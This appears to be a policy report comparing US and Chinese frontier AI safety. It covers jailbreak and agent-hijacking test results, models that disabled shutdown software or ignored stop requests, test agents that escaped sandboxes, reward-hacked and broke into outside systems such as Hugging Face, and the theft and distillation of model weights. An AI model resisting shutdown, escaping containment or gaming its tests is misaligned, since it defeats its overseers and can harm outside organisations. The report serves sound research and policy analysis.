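The 94% jailbreak figure for DeepSeek's R1-0528 comes from CAISI's first report, which also covers agent hijacking. An attacker hijacks an AI agent by hiding instructions in something it reads, such as an email. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than those running on the American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. DeepSeek's R1 tried to steal two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for American models, according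 to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*.

CAISI's report on V4 Pro covered only capability and cost, so it can't settle whether DeepSeek's safeguards had improved. Its report on GLM-5.2 did test safeguards, with mixed results:

- **Malicious hacking requests.** CAISI put 30 requests with an openly criminal purpose to the model, then repeated them with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them both times.
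- **Building attacks.** On ten tasks that involved turning a software flaw into a working attack, with no openly malicious purpose, the model never refused.
- **Sensitive biology.** GLM-5.2 answered more questions than the American models, and in more detail, but fewer than the other Chinese models tested.
- **Hijacking.** None of 31 public attacks succeeded. Against attacks that CAISI's software tailored to the model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones.

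Nine months after CAISI reported on DeepSeek, another Chinese developer had a model that resisted common jailbreaks fairly well. This is evidence that weak safeguards aren't a fixed feature of Chinese AI, though it isn't a measured trend, because the two models come from different companies. The biology result is the most worrying for catastrophic risk, but CAISI measured only whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether its answers were correct.

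CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and tested the American models through their makers' services, with the usual filters on. A criminal would have roughly the same access, since anyone can download GLM-5.2. But the tests don't measure what Z.ai's own service would block. CAISI also left GLM-5.2's refusal training intact, although someone with the weights can remove it.

In the joint test, Kimi K3 attempted every attack despite its safeguards. The evaluators had switched off the American models' outer filters to measure the models' full abilities, so the test can't show how much better American safeguards would have done.

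American safeguards also fail. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, every system that UK AISI had tested remained vulnerable to some bypass, and protection varied between companies. In February 2026 the institute described an automated technique for producing general-purpose jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The American advantage is therefore that attackers need more skill and effort, which still matters because most people who might misuse a model have little skill and would make little effort.

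### Shutdown tests

A model's safeguards against misuse are weak evidence of whether its operators can control it, so some evaluators test whether models let their operators shut them down. In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety company whose core members come from Tsinghua University, published 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. When researchers warned the model that it was about to be shut down, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. When they explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it did so in 2%, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. In another test it stopped a second agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere. Fangcun also found that the model was safer than earlier V4 versions in several tests, including ones about blackmail.

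Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) gave four American and three Chinese models the same shutdown test in *ShutdownMod*. They inserted a request to stop into recordings of agents at work and observed how each model responded. In the main version, the model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator. They varied the task, the wording and the moment of interruption, and collected 63,000 responses.

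The table gives results for Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. The last column comes from a separate test in which the researchers hid a fake stop request in a file or other data the agent read.

| Model | Home | Didn't comply, signature check available | Didn't comply, no signature check | Obeyed a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | China | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
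| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | China | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | US | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | US | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | US | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | US | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

With the signature check, the American models complied more reliably on this benchmark. They were also more reliable on recorded conversations with software developers, where all four always complied. Without the check, Anthropic's Fable 5 ignored more requests than DeepSeek V4 Pro. Three of the American models were also much easier to stop with a fake request, a weakness that an attacker could use to disable an agent guarding a network.

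Doubt about who sent the request explains only part of the resistance. In about 61% of the failures to comply in the developer conversations, the model had already checked the signature and confirmed the request was genuine. Some models put finishing the job ahead of stopping. When told to stop because its budget was nearly gone, Kimi K3 wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget."

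These rates aren't comparable with Fangcun's 39%. Fangcun counted cases in which the model disabled the shutdown software, while Biyani and colleagues counted any failure to stop and tested a different DeepSeek model. Their sample is also too small to show much about countries in general, and Qwen 3.8 27B is a small model.

Other tests have found similar problems in American models. In July UK AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. In September it found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without being asked, carried out simulated supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that others install. With OpenAI's hacking filters off, it did so in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). According to *AM-Bench* (2026), a study of misbehaving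 agents, some models may look compliant only because they don't understand what is at stake. If so, a weaker model's good results may not last as it becomes more capable.

### The evaluators' interests and access

CAISI works for a government that wants American companies to beat the foreign ones CAISI tests. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented its DeepSeek report as evidence that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. One of the report's main findings was how often DeepSeek's models repeated Communist Party narratives, which has little to do with catastrophic risk. Chinese officials have complained of false test reports on AI models.

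There are still good reasons to trust CAISI's measurements. It publishes its set-up and its limits, it reported results favorable to GLM-5.2, and UK AISI took part in the Kimi K3 test. What it chooses to publish is a bigger problem. According to Asia Society, officials told CAISI in June 2026 to hold back its evaluations, yet it published the reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July. Its agreements with American companies don't provide for publishing results. The public therefore gets CAISI reports on weaknesses in Chinese models but no comparable series on American ones.

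Fangcun said it received no money, free computing or special access from DeepSeek. It tested the model through the paid public interface, so its results describe the service customers get. CAISI instead ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines. Fangcun couldn't examine the model's training or unreleased versions. It also warned that the model often seemed to recognise it was being tested and might behave differently in normal use.

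Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, told the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that the purpose was to highlight problems common to large models, not problems specific to DeepSeek. He has a commercial interest in demand for outside testing, but Fangcun is a Chinese company that published a 39% failure rate for one of the country's best-known models, so it is not obviously protecting national champions.

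Independent assessment of Chinese models is lacking because most safety tests were built around models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology has found serious risks in Chinese models, but it anonymises most of the results, according to ChinAI. Customers and foreign governments therefore don't know which companies did badly, though regulators may.

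### Agents that reached outside systems

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models with reduced safeguards. The models communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited flaws in shared infrastructure, reached the internet and entered other organisations' systems. OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model of about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol. METR investigated independently and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test's scoring program worked.

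Hugging Face noticed the break-in, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the stolen credentials and told the police, without knowing that the break-in came from an AI experiment. It disclosed the attack publicly on 16 July, three days after the attack ended. OpenAI connected its logs to the break-in only on the weekend of 18 July, and the two companies first spoke around 20 July, according to the newsletter Memorandum, which cites Reuters. OpenAI published its own account on 21 July and a full technical report on 26 August.

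OpenAI says in that report that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. This is reassuring about customers' agents, but it means the company tested a highly capable model without protections it already had.

Other incidents came to light over the following weeks:

| What happened | When | How it came out | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July; OpenAI followed about 21 July | 3 days, then about 5 more |
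| Anthropic models breached three organisations during misconfigured tests | From April | Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July | Up to almost four months |
| An OpenAI agent in training got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot | 20 September | OpenAI reported it by 25 September | About 5 days |

The Anthropic incidents involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and the package ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Reuters reported a fourth Anthropic incident in September. The Associated Press reported the same month that OpenAI agents had probed American government websites over the summer.

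Government testers also lost control of agents. UK AISI disclosed that agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during a routine cyber evaluation. Its follow-up in October examined why Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack. The institute has since tightened security in its test environment. Dangerous-capability evaluations require letting a model attempt dangerous things, so a poorly isolated test can cause the harm it was meant to prevent.

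### What Chinese technical papers admit

Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian think tank ASPI, searched Chinese developers' technical papers for similar cases in October 2026. He found many agents that had looked for ways to cheat, but no developer that admitted to an agent breaking out of a properly secured sandbox (an isolated test environment) or causing an incident on somebody else's systems. No outside evaluator had produced evidence of either.

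DeepSeek disclosed the most. Its model reached GitHub, a site where programmers share code, even though the developers had blocked other routes to it. The model also tried to forge official system instructions and brought down internal systems. Xiaomi and Z.ai reported that their agents used the sandboxes' network access to look for answers outside the test. Moonshot wrote that Kimi K3 sometimes crashed its systems during training, but didn't mention the model leaving the sandbox to find answers. When the American start-up Frontier Security tested Kimi K3 in a badly configured sandbox in August, the model went straight to GitHub. MiniMax was the least open of the companies on this subject.

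The underlying cause is the same in both countries. Developers train agents by rewarding high scores, and agents find ways to score well without doing the task as intended, a behaviour researchers call reward hacking. Alibaba's Qwen team described it in a June paper as "an inevitable consequence of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective". In September Alibaba compared its Qwen3.8 with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai, and found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most inclined to try to leave its sandbox to find answers. Alibaba competes with Z.ai, and Alibaba didn't measure whether the attempts succeeded.

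Chinese companies also have less freedom to publish. Z.ai used to publish a list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, and said the list included only flaws that were already public. It has since removed the list from its website and says it will publish future findings through state databases. Colville warns that technical papers can't replace an incident-reporting system, because companies and Chinese leaders can decide what goes into the papers.

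### Why incident counts can't rank countries

The public record now contains several American incidents and no comparable Chinese one. It would be a mistake to infer that Chinese developers control their agents better. The number of incidents the public can expect to learn about is roughly

K = N × r × d

where N is the number of times a country's developers run an agent capable of breaking out, r is the chance that it does so on each run, and d is the chance that the public finds out. Good governance mostly lowers r, but outsiders see only K.

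In a hypothetical example, country A runs 10,000 such tests, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance of a breakout, and the public learns about 80% of the breakouts. On average, A would have five breakouts and four public incidents. Country B runs 1,000 tests, each with a 1 in 500 chance of a breakout, and the public learns about a quarter of them. On average, B would have two breakouts and 0.5 public incidents. B's practices are four times as dangerous per test, yet if the breakouts are independent, there is about a 61% chance that the public never learns of any breakout in B.

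The three factors differ between the United States and China. American developers have more compute and more capable models, so they probably run more tests in which a serious breakout is possible. Chinese models are capable of one too. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), a reproduction of the July incident, describes how Z.ai's GLM 5.2 chained several exploits to steal a token, then tried to use it to get the test's answer from Hugging Face.

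Neither the United States nor China generally requires companies to tell the public about an incident. But an American victim can announce a break-in and journalists can investigate it, and both OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts. Colville thinks disclosure by developers or victims is less reliable in China, where public information about emergencies has declined under Xi Jinping.

Luck matters as well, because OpenAI made the connection only after Hugging Face noticed and announced the intrusion. If the agents had attacked a company with weaker monitoring, the incident might still be unknown, even to OpenAI.

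The known incidents therefore set a minimum for American failures, but the absence of known Chinese incidents is only weak evidence that none occurred. Running the same test on models from both countries gives a better comparison, because every model gets the same number of chances to misbehave and the researchers see all the results. In these tests, American models obey genuine shutdown requests more reliably than Chinese models do, but nobody has shown that American companies are better at isolating the agents they test.

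### The US–China incident channel

After a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold regular talks, as Axios reported. The next exchange was due by November.

A channel could help most by speeding up the search for an attack's cause. Hugging Face did not know at first who had broken in. If hundreds of agents from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might reasonably suspect an American military operation. A quick message saying that the attackers were an escaped experiment, with technical details that Chinese engineers could check, might prevent retaliation and help the engineers stop the attack.

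But a government can pass on only what it knows. In July OpenAI took days to identify its agents, and no federal law would have required it to tell Washington once it had. Chinese companies must report serious network incidents within hours, so Beijing would often know sooner, but it could choose not to share what it learned. A channel between the two governments would solve neither problem, and because its messages would be private, it wouldn't make public incident counts more reliable.

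Before the channel existed, Sheehan (2026) described in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* what talks between the two governments could achieve without trust or binding agreements. He wants them to share methods of testing for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading human control. Some of those methods could also help a rival build better models. As an illustration, he suggests that a technique making a model 25% safer and 2% more capable would be worth sharing even with an adversary.

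Sheehan also expects the talks to help each government judge how seriously the other takes a risk. Officials can't take the other side's word for it, but a detailed conversation often reveals whether someone has thought hard about a problem. Without this information, each side will assume the other is racing ahead recklessly, which gives it a reason to do the same. He warns against loosening chip controls in return for more safety work from China, because he doubts a government would do the work properly as a grudging concession. If that trade is all Chinese officials want, he thinks the Americans should walk away.

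## Protection of model weights against theft

A state cannot enforce its rules on stolen copies of a model developed there. In June 2026 BIS could force Anthropic to take Fable 5 offline within days because Anthropic controlled the copies. Neither that order nor a recall by the European Commission would have affected copies already held by a foreign intelligence service. Concentrating compute in allied states keeps frontier models under those states' rules only as long as the weights are not stolen, so how well those states protect weights is a separate test of their governance.

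Stealing a model is also far cheaper than training one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, cites a reported $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4, whereas running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words). That works out to under $7 per million words. A thief would still need chips and knowledge of the model's architecture, but RAND thinks the architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights because so many engineers work with it. Large models are easier to defend because a transfer of several terabytes is easier to notice.

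### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed about 30 specialists and listed 38 ways to steal weights, including password guessing, bribery and armed break-ins. It then defined five security levels, each based on the kind of attacker a system should be able to withstand.

| Level | Attacker | Typical examples | Some of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted attacks | Standard commercial security products |
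| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Individual hackers, groups with other priorities | Weights stay on servers, and staff track every copy |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Well-known hacking groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Intelligence agencies | Hardware limits how fast data can leave; weights stay protected even while in use |
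| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A handful of operations | Outside production use, weights sit on a network with no outside connection |

The difference between SL3 and SL4 matters most for the compute-concentration argument. China is the excluded state that could do the most with a stolen frontier model, so the attacker to plan for is an intelligence service, and security that stops criminals may not stop it. RAND cites a 2023 statement by the FBI's director that implied China had more than 175,000 hackers.

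RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 wasn't yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in 2026, is a first draft of requirements for an SL5 system. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the lead researcher on RAND's 2024 report, proposes a national programme to build one.

RAND's upper security levels are rough guides, because its experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the rest. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. RAND's estimates of an attacker's chances apply to a single operation, so an agency that keeps trying has better odds.

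### What American developers promise

Developers don't publish the security level they have reached. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker said this was "not publicly stated anywhere", and that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' machines, including laptops. A company that did so would fall short of SL2. Outsiders can therefore compare only companies' security commitments and known failures.

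Anthropic's security standard for its more capable models, ASL-3, aims for them to be "highly protected against non-state attackers attempting to steal model weights", in the words of the company's earlier policy. That aim is close to RAND's SL3. Anthropic brought the standard into force in May 2025 and in the same month narrowed it to exclude sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a foreign state, according to its change log (Anthropic, 2026). Previously it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated" insiders working for a state. SL3 covers insiders generally, so Anthropic's standard covers less than SL3.

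The controls Anthropic planned for ASL-3 are still substantial. They include granting access to weights only temporarily and with several people's approval, allowing only approved software on employees' computers, and planting fake weights as bait for intruders.

Anthropic once promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate security, which pointed towards SL4 for later models. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company's February 2026 policy instead made SL4 a recommendation for the whole industry. They stress that Anthropic lowered none of its existing protections and promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better security if the cost was comparable. They also think dropping a promise is more honest than keeping one the company wouldn't follow.

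Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) says the company gave up its SL4 commitment because a single developer may find the strictest protections impossible without help from other companies or governments. It cites RAND's finding that SL5 isn't currently possible, but RAND did not say the same of SL4. The better defence is that SL4 would slow Anthropic's work while its rivals carried on at full speed. Anthropic argues strongly for keeping chips from China but doesn't promise, on its own, to protect its weights from Chinese state hackers.

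The other American developers' 2025 frameworks were no firmer on this point. Google DeepMind matched RAND's security levels to particular capabilities, up to SL4 for a model that could fully automate its AI research teams, but said it might not adopt the measures unless other developers did. xAI aimed to stop motivated non-state attackers. OpenAI used its own security standard instead of RAND's. Meta promised to prevent theft of its most dangerous category of model as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable.

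### Breaches and outside checks

In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that contractors at its data-labelling suppliers had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its models. The contractors had used Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, and for about two weeks the model they could reach had no filters blocking dangerous biology. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic contained the model within 90 minutes of learning about the access. Anthropic says nobody took any weights. A key only lets its holder send requests to a model, and the company can cancel it.

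The breach is still a poor sign for Anthropic's security against spies, because it lasted several weeks and Anthropic learned of it from a tip. An intelligence service would work more quietly than the contractors did. An outside supplier also ran the misconfigured test environment behind the breaches that Anthropic disclosed in July, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic didn't notice that problem until it reviewed its old records after OpenAI's incident (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026). RAND lists suppliers among the routes to stolen weights, and both failures suggest that Anthropic's security is weaker at its suppliers than inside its own network.

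Independent checks mostly cover subjects other than the security of model weights. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and its *Risk Report* (2026) from February has a section on model weight security, but the company wrote that section itself. METR examined a different part of the report in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) and thought a survey Anthropic relied on was little evidence about overall risk. A similar review of Anthropic's security might find similar weaknesses. In April 2026, a trust that helps oversee Anthropic gained the power to request outside reviews of the reports, but Mowshowitz notes that it hadn't requested one for the August report. The four research groups that OpenAI admitted in November are studying its models' behaviour, not how well it protects weights from spies.

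### Chinese developers

The commitments that Chinese companies signed in December 2024 don't specify which attackers the companies' security should withstand. Without published safety frameworks, outsiders can't place these companies on RAND's security scale as they can Anthropic. The public evidence isn't enough to judge whether DeepSeek's or Alibaba's security is better or worse than OpenAI's.

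Chinese developers also have less to protect. They often publish their weights, so security matters only before release and for the models they hold back. Their models trail American ones by months, so an American agency would gain less by stealing one.

RAND also warns that companies have a much harder time keeping weights secure in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power at home. It names no country, but a 2017 Chinese law requires organisations to support state intelligence work. A Chinese developer could keep foreign spies out and still be unable to refuse its own government access to the weights, which could allow the state to misuse them.

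### What the law requires

No law compared here expressly requires a frontier developer to protect its weights against another state's intelligence service.

The EU's AI Act imposes the most specific duty, requiring cybersecurity protection for models with systemic risk. Companies that sign the Code of Practice must also say which attackers their security is meant to stop. These must include insiders and non-state outsiders, but foreign states only if the company expects them to attack. The Code exempts a model from its security commitment if a more capable one is already available for download, so a developer whose model falls behind the best open Chinese one could stop applying that commitment.

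Under California's SB 53, a large developer sets its own standard for securing unreleased weights and must then meet it. A theft counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, so if a foreign agency copied a model and kept it for its own research, the developer would probably have no duty under this law to report the theft. Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that federal legislation treat any unauthorised removal of weights as a critical safety incident, which would close this gap.

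US federal law punishes the theft of model weights under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, but it does not require developers to secure them. Biden's executive order on AI had at least made developers report how they protected their weights. Britain has no security duty specific to frontier models.

Chinese law is stricter in general terms. Under the Cybersecurity Law, operators grade their networks on five levels according to the harm a failure would cause. The national standard for this grading scheme describes level four as protection against well-resourced, state-level hostile organisations. No other rule considered here mentions that kind of attacker. But the standard wasn't written for model weights, and it would help only if a developer's training systems were graded level four. Most commercial systems are graded level three or below. The Data Security Law adds duties for "important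 data", which may or may not include weights. The four-hour reporting rule would also cover a serious break-in to steal weights.

### Distillation

Most recent accusations against Chinese developers concern distillation, not stolen weights. Distillation means training a model on another model's answers. It is common in the industry, but Chinese companies are accused of doing it with American models without permission.

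In April 2026 the White House accused China of "industrial-scale campaigns" to extract American models' capabilities (Semafor's *US accuses China of AI theft*). In July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Michael Kratsios of the White House science office described distillation as stealing, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*. In September the cybersecurity agency CISA, the NSA and the FBI issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai.

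Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports allegations by CISA and other agencies that six Chinese companies have taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The agencies say the companies used pools of paid accounts and grey-market resellers that hide where requests come from. They also say DeepSeek used the material to help train its R1 and V3 models, and that its reported training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of that data. They think the Chinese government probably knew.

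According to Kendra Schaefer on the Trivium China Podcast, the Chinese reply is that banning distillation would be an unfair trading practice and a sign that the United States wants technological hegemony. This argument is about whether distillation is wrong and leaves open whether the six companies did it. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China also threatened "countermeasures" if Washington tries to constrain its AI models.

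Even if every allegation is true, it's unclear how much the companies gained. Transformer notes that nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of Kimi's ability came from distillation and how much from the company's own engineers. The amount of distilled data is small next to a full training set. RAND cites a rumour that GPT-4's training data exceeded 10 terabytes, or roughly two trillion tokens. Ten billion distilled tokens would be about half a percent of that. They could still be unusually valuable, because worked examples of reasoning are harder to find than ordinary web text.

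Distillation and theft also transfer different things:

| | Stolen weights | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | All of them, at once | Partial copies of the skills the answers demonstrate |
| Chips needed | Enough to run the model | Enough to train a new model |
| Refusal training | Comes along, but the thief can train it away | Carries over only if the new developer trains on refusals or adds its own |
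| Filters and monitoring around the model | Stay with the original developer | Stay with the original developer |
| Can the original developer cut off access? | No | Yes, for future requests |

CAISI's jailbreak tests fit the third row. The American agencies accuse both DeepSeek and Z.ai of distillation, yet Z.ai's GLM-5.2 resisted jailbreaks much better than DeepSeek's R1-0528. CAISI used different tests and wasn't studying distillation, but the results tentatively suggest that a model's safeguards depend more on what its developer chooses to add than on whose answers it learned from.

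The agencies advise American companies to verify customers' identities and look for accounts that run around the clock. They also suggest secretly giving suspected distillers worse answers or moving them to a weaker model. Independent safety testers also send large volumes of automated requests, so a company could mistake them for distillers and mislead them about the model they are testing. These measures don't stop a developer from buying records of other people's conversations with a model, which Martindale describes as harder to prevent.

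Securing model weights does not protect the techniques behind better models. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal these techniques, and notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough for some of these methods.

### A careful leader and a capable thief

Suppose state A leads in AI and governs it well, while state B trails and governs it badly. B would need about six and a half months to build a model as good as A's best, which is the gap 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives between the best Chinese and American models. Over those months, the model would carry a 1% risk of catastrophe if held by a state with no safety rules. A's rules would remove 80% of that risk, and B's would remove 20%.

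If the weights stay in A, the risk is 0.2%. If B steals them on the first day, B adds 0.8%, for a total of 1%, the same as if one state with no rules held the model alone. If the chance of theft is 50%, the expected risk is 0.6%. Another state, C, has rules that remove only 60% of the risk, but B has just a 10% chance of stealing its weights. If C leads instead of A, the expected risk is 0.4% plus 0.08%, or 0.48%. C is therefore safer than A despite its weaker rules, unless A cuts its chance of theft below 35%.

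Chip controls still help after a theft. If B can run only a quarter as many copies as it would like, and its part of the risk shrinks in proportion, a theft that is certain to happen adds 0.2% rather than 0.8%. A proportional reduction is plausible for large swarms of hacking agents, but less so for biological weapons, where a few copies might give an attacker all the advice they need.

Theft also undermines the plan to use a lead for safety work. If B has a 5% chance each month of stealing A's best model, and a theft ends the lead, a 12-month lead lasts about 9 months on average and a 24-month lead about 14, so doubling the lead adds less than five months. Cutting the monthly chance of theft to 1% makes the 24-month lead last about 21 months on average, so in this example better security helps more than another year's lead. A long pause also gives thieves more time to take the model that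 A is holding back.

The most valuable target may be an unreleased model. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic plans to keep a model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 for internal use only. If internal models are about two months ahead of public ones, as METR estimated, a thief who stole one could gain more than eight months, compared with six and a half from stealing a public model.

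## Publishing model weights in the United States and China

OpenAI and Anthropic try to keep their best models' weights secret, while several Chinese developers publish theirs for anyone to download. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at the time. Neither country's national law requires a developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities before publishing its weights.

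### What publication changes

A company that keeps its weights private sees the requests people send to the model. It can filter them, close an account or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, anyone with enough chips can run the model without the company knowing, and most people outside the excluded states can rent the chips.

Users can also alter the model. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* describes "abliterated" models, copies whose refusals somebody has removed. Many are on Hugging Face, so a user can download one without knowing how to make it. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, told the magazine that abliteration gives a model no new abilities, and that perhaps nobody has checked whether the answers it unlocks are accurate. Because users can remove refusals, CAISI regards its safeguard results for GLM-5.2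 as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

Publication is also permanent. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy, points out in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* that withdrawing published weights would have no practical effect, because copies would still be online. The developer can't repair those copies either. If researchers discovered after publication that a model gave accurate advice on growing a pathogen, the developer could add a filter to its own service, but others could keep using their copies without it.

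Publishing weights gives outsiders access that they don't have with closed models. CAISI could test GLM-5.2 without asking Z.ai, but it gets access to unreleased American models only when their developers agree. Any university can study how an open model works internally, and a company can run one on its own machines without sending private data to the developer.

### Who publishes what

The gaps in this table for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot come from the CAISI and UK AISI tests. The figures for Xiaomi, the phone maker behind the MiMo models, come from an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Xiaomi reported its own score on that index in September 2026.

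| Models | Gap to the best closed models | Release practice |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months overall | Published the weights in April 2026; set conditions for later models in December |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2: six months overall, four in hacking | Published both; reviewed GLM-5.3's security first |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | Reached step 17 of a 32-step attack, against 28.5 for the best American models | Published the weights; gave the later K3.1 Pro weaker hacking skills |
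| Alibaba's Qwen | The open versions are smaller than the flagship | Holds back the flagship's weights |
| Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 46 points, against 58 for the leading closed model | Published the weights |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | Close to a small OpenAI model released four months earlier | Published worst-case tests; holds back the flagship's weights |

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers retrained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, and found that it stayed below the company's "High" risk threshold. This is the right test for an open model, because a malicious user can retrain it too. The researchers also judged that gpt-oss added little to what existing open models, several of them Chinese, could do.

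According to CAISI, Z.ai reported no results for GLM-5.2 on hacking, agent security or safeguards, and none of the major Chinese developers had published the full set of dangerous-capability tests that SemiAnalysis looked for. Some may test privately. In 2025 DIGITIMES relayed a South China Morning Post report, based on unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had completed an evaluation of frontier risks. It said Chinese companies keep such work confidential because the authorities are wary of AI risks and the companies don't want to damage market confidence.

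The other main Western publishers are Meta, Nvidia and the French developer Mistral. According to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, many Chinese laboratories first built on Meta's Llama models, before DeepSeek and others overtook Llama. In July 2026 Webster wrote that Chinese laboratories supplied practically all the world's up-to-date open language models. Meta released a new open model, Muse Glimmer, the following month, and Nvidia publishes the weights of its Nemotron models. Mistral was the only one of the three without a published safety framework when Stelling and colleagues checked.

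### How long a closed model's lead lasts

Epoch AI estimates that the best open models are about four months behind the best closed ones. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, estimated just over four months in September, according to Tom's Hardware. UK AISI estimates a gap of four to seven months in hacking ability.

These are averages, and the gap for a particular dangerous ability may be longer. In the Chrome browser test, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on a target, which the best American models often did. The estimates also start from a closed model's release, though its developer may have been using it internally for months by then.

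Suppose an American company releases a closed model in January that can attack a power company without human help, and an equally capable open model appears in June. Suppose also that 1,000 people a month would use such a model for an attack, and that the American company's safeguards stop 95% of them. From January to May, 250 people get help instead of 5,000. From June they can all switch to the open model with its refusals removed, so the American safeguards no longer stop anyone. The total for the year is 7,250, compared with 12,000 if the American company had no safeguards.

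Perfect safeguards on the American model would reduce the total only to 7,000. If the open model arrived after six months instead of five, the total would fall to 6,300, so in this example delaying the open model by a month helps almost four times as much as perfecting the closed model's safeguards. The figures after June are too high if some attackers lack the skill or money to run an open model. Meanwhile, the American company will probably have released a stronger model, and its safeguards will still matter for anything the open models can't do.

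The five months help more if defenders use them to prepare. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations for defensive security work and did not release it to the public. If defenders with early access fixed half the vulnerable systems by June, the 7,000 people who turned to the open model would find half as many targets. Biological attacks are harder to prepare for because developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes longer than five months.

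Criminals already use open models. CrowdStrike, an American security company, said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries, Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. That doesn't show how many of the attacks would have failed without the model.

Chip controls can't stop a criminal in an allied state from running Chinese weights on rented American chips. But if they slow the Chinese developers, they lengthen the delay before an equally capable open model appears, and that delay matters most in the example.

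### Reasons for publishing and for keeping weights closed

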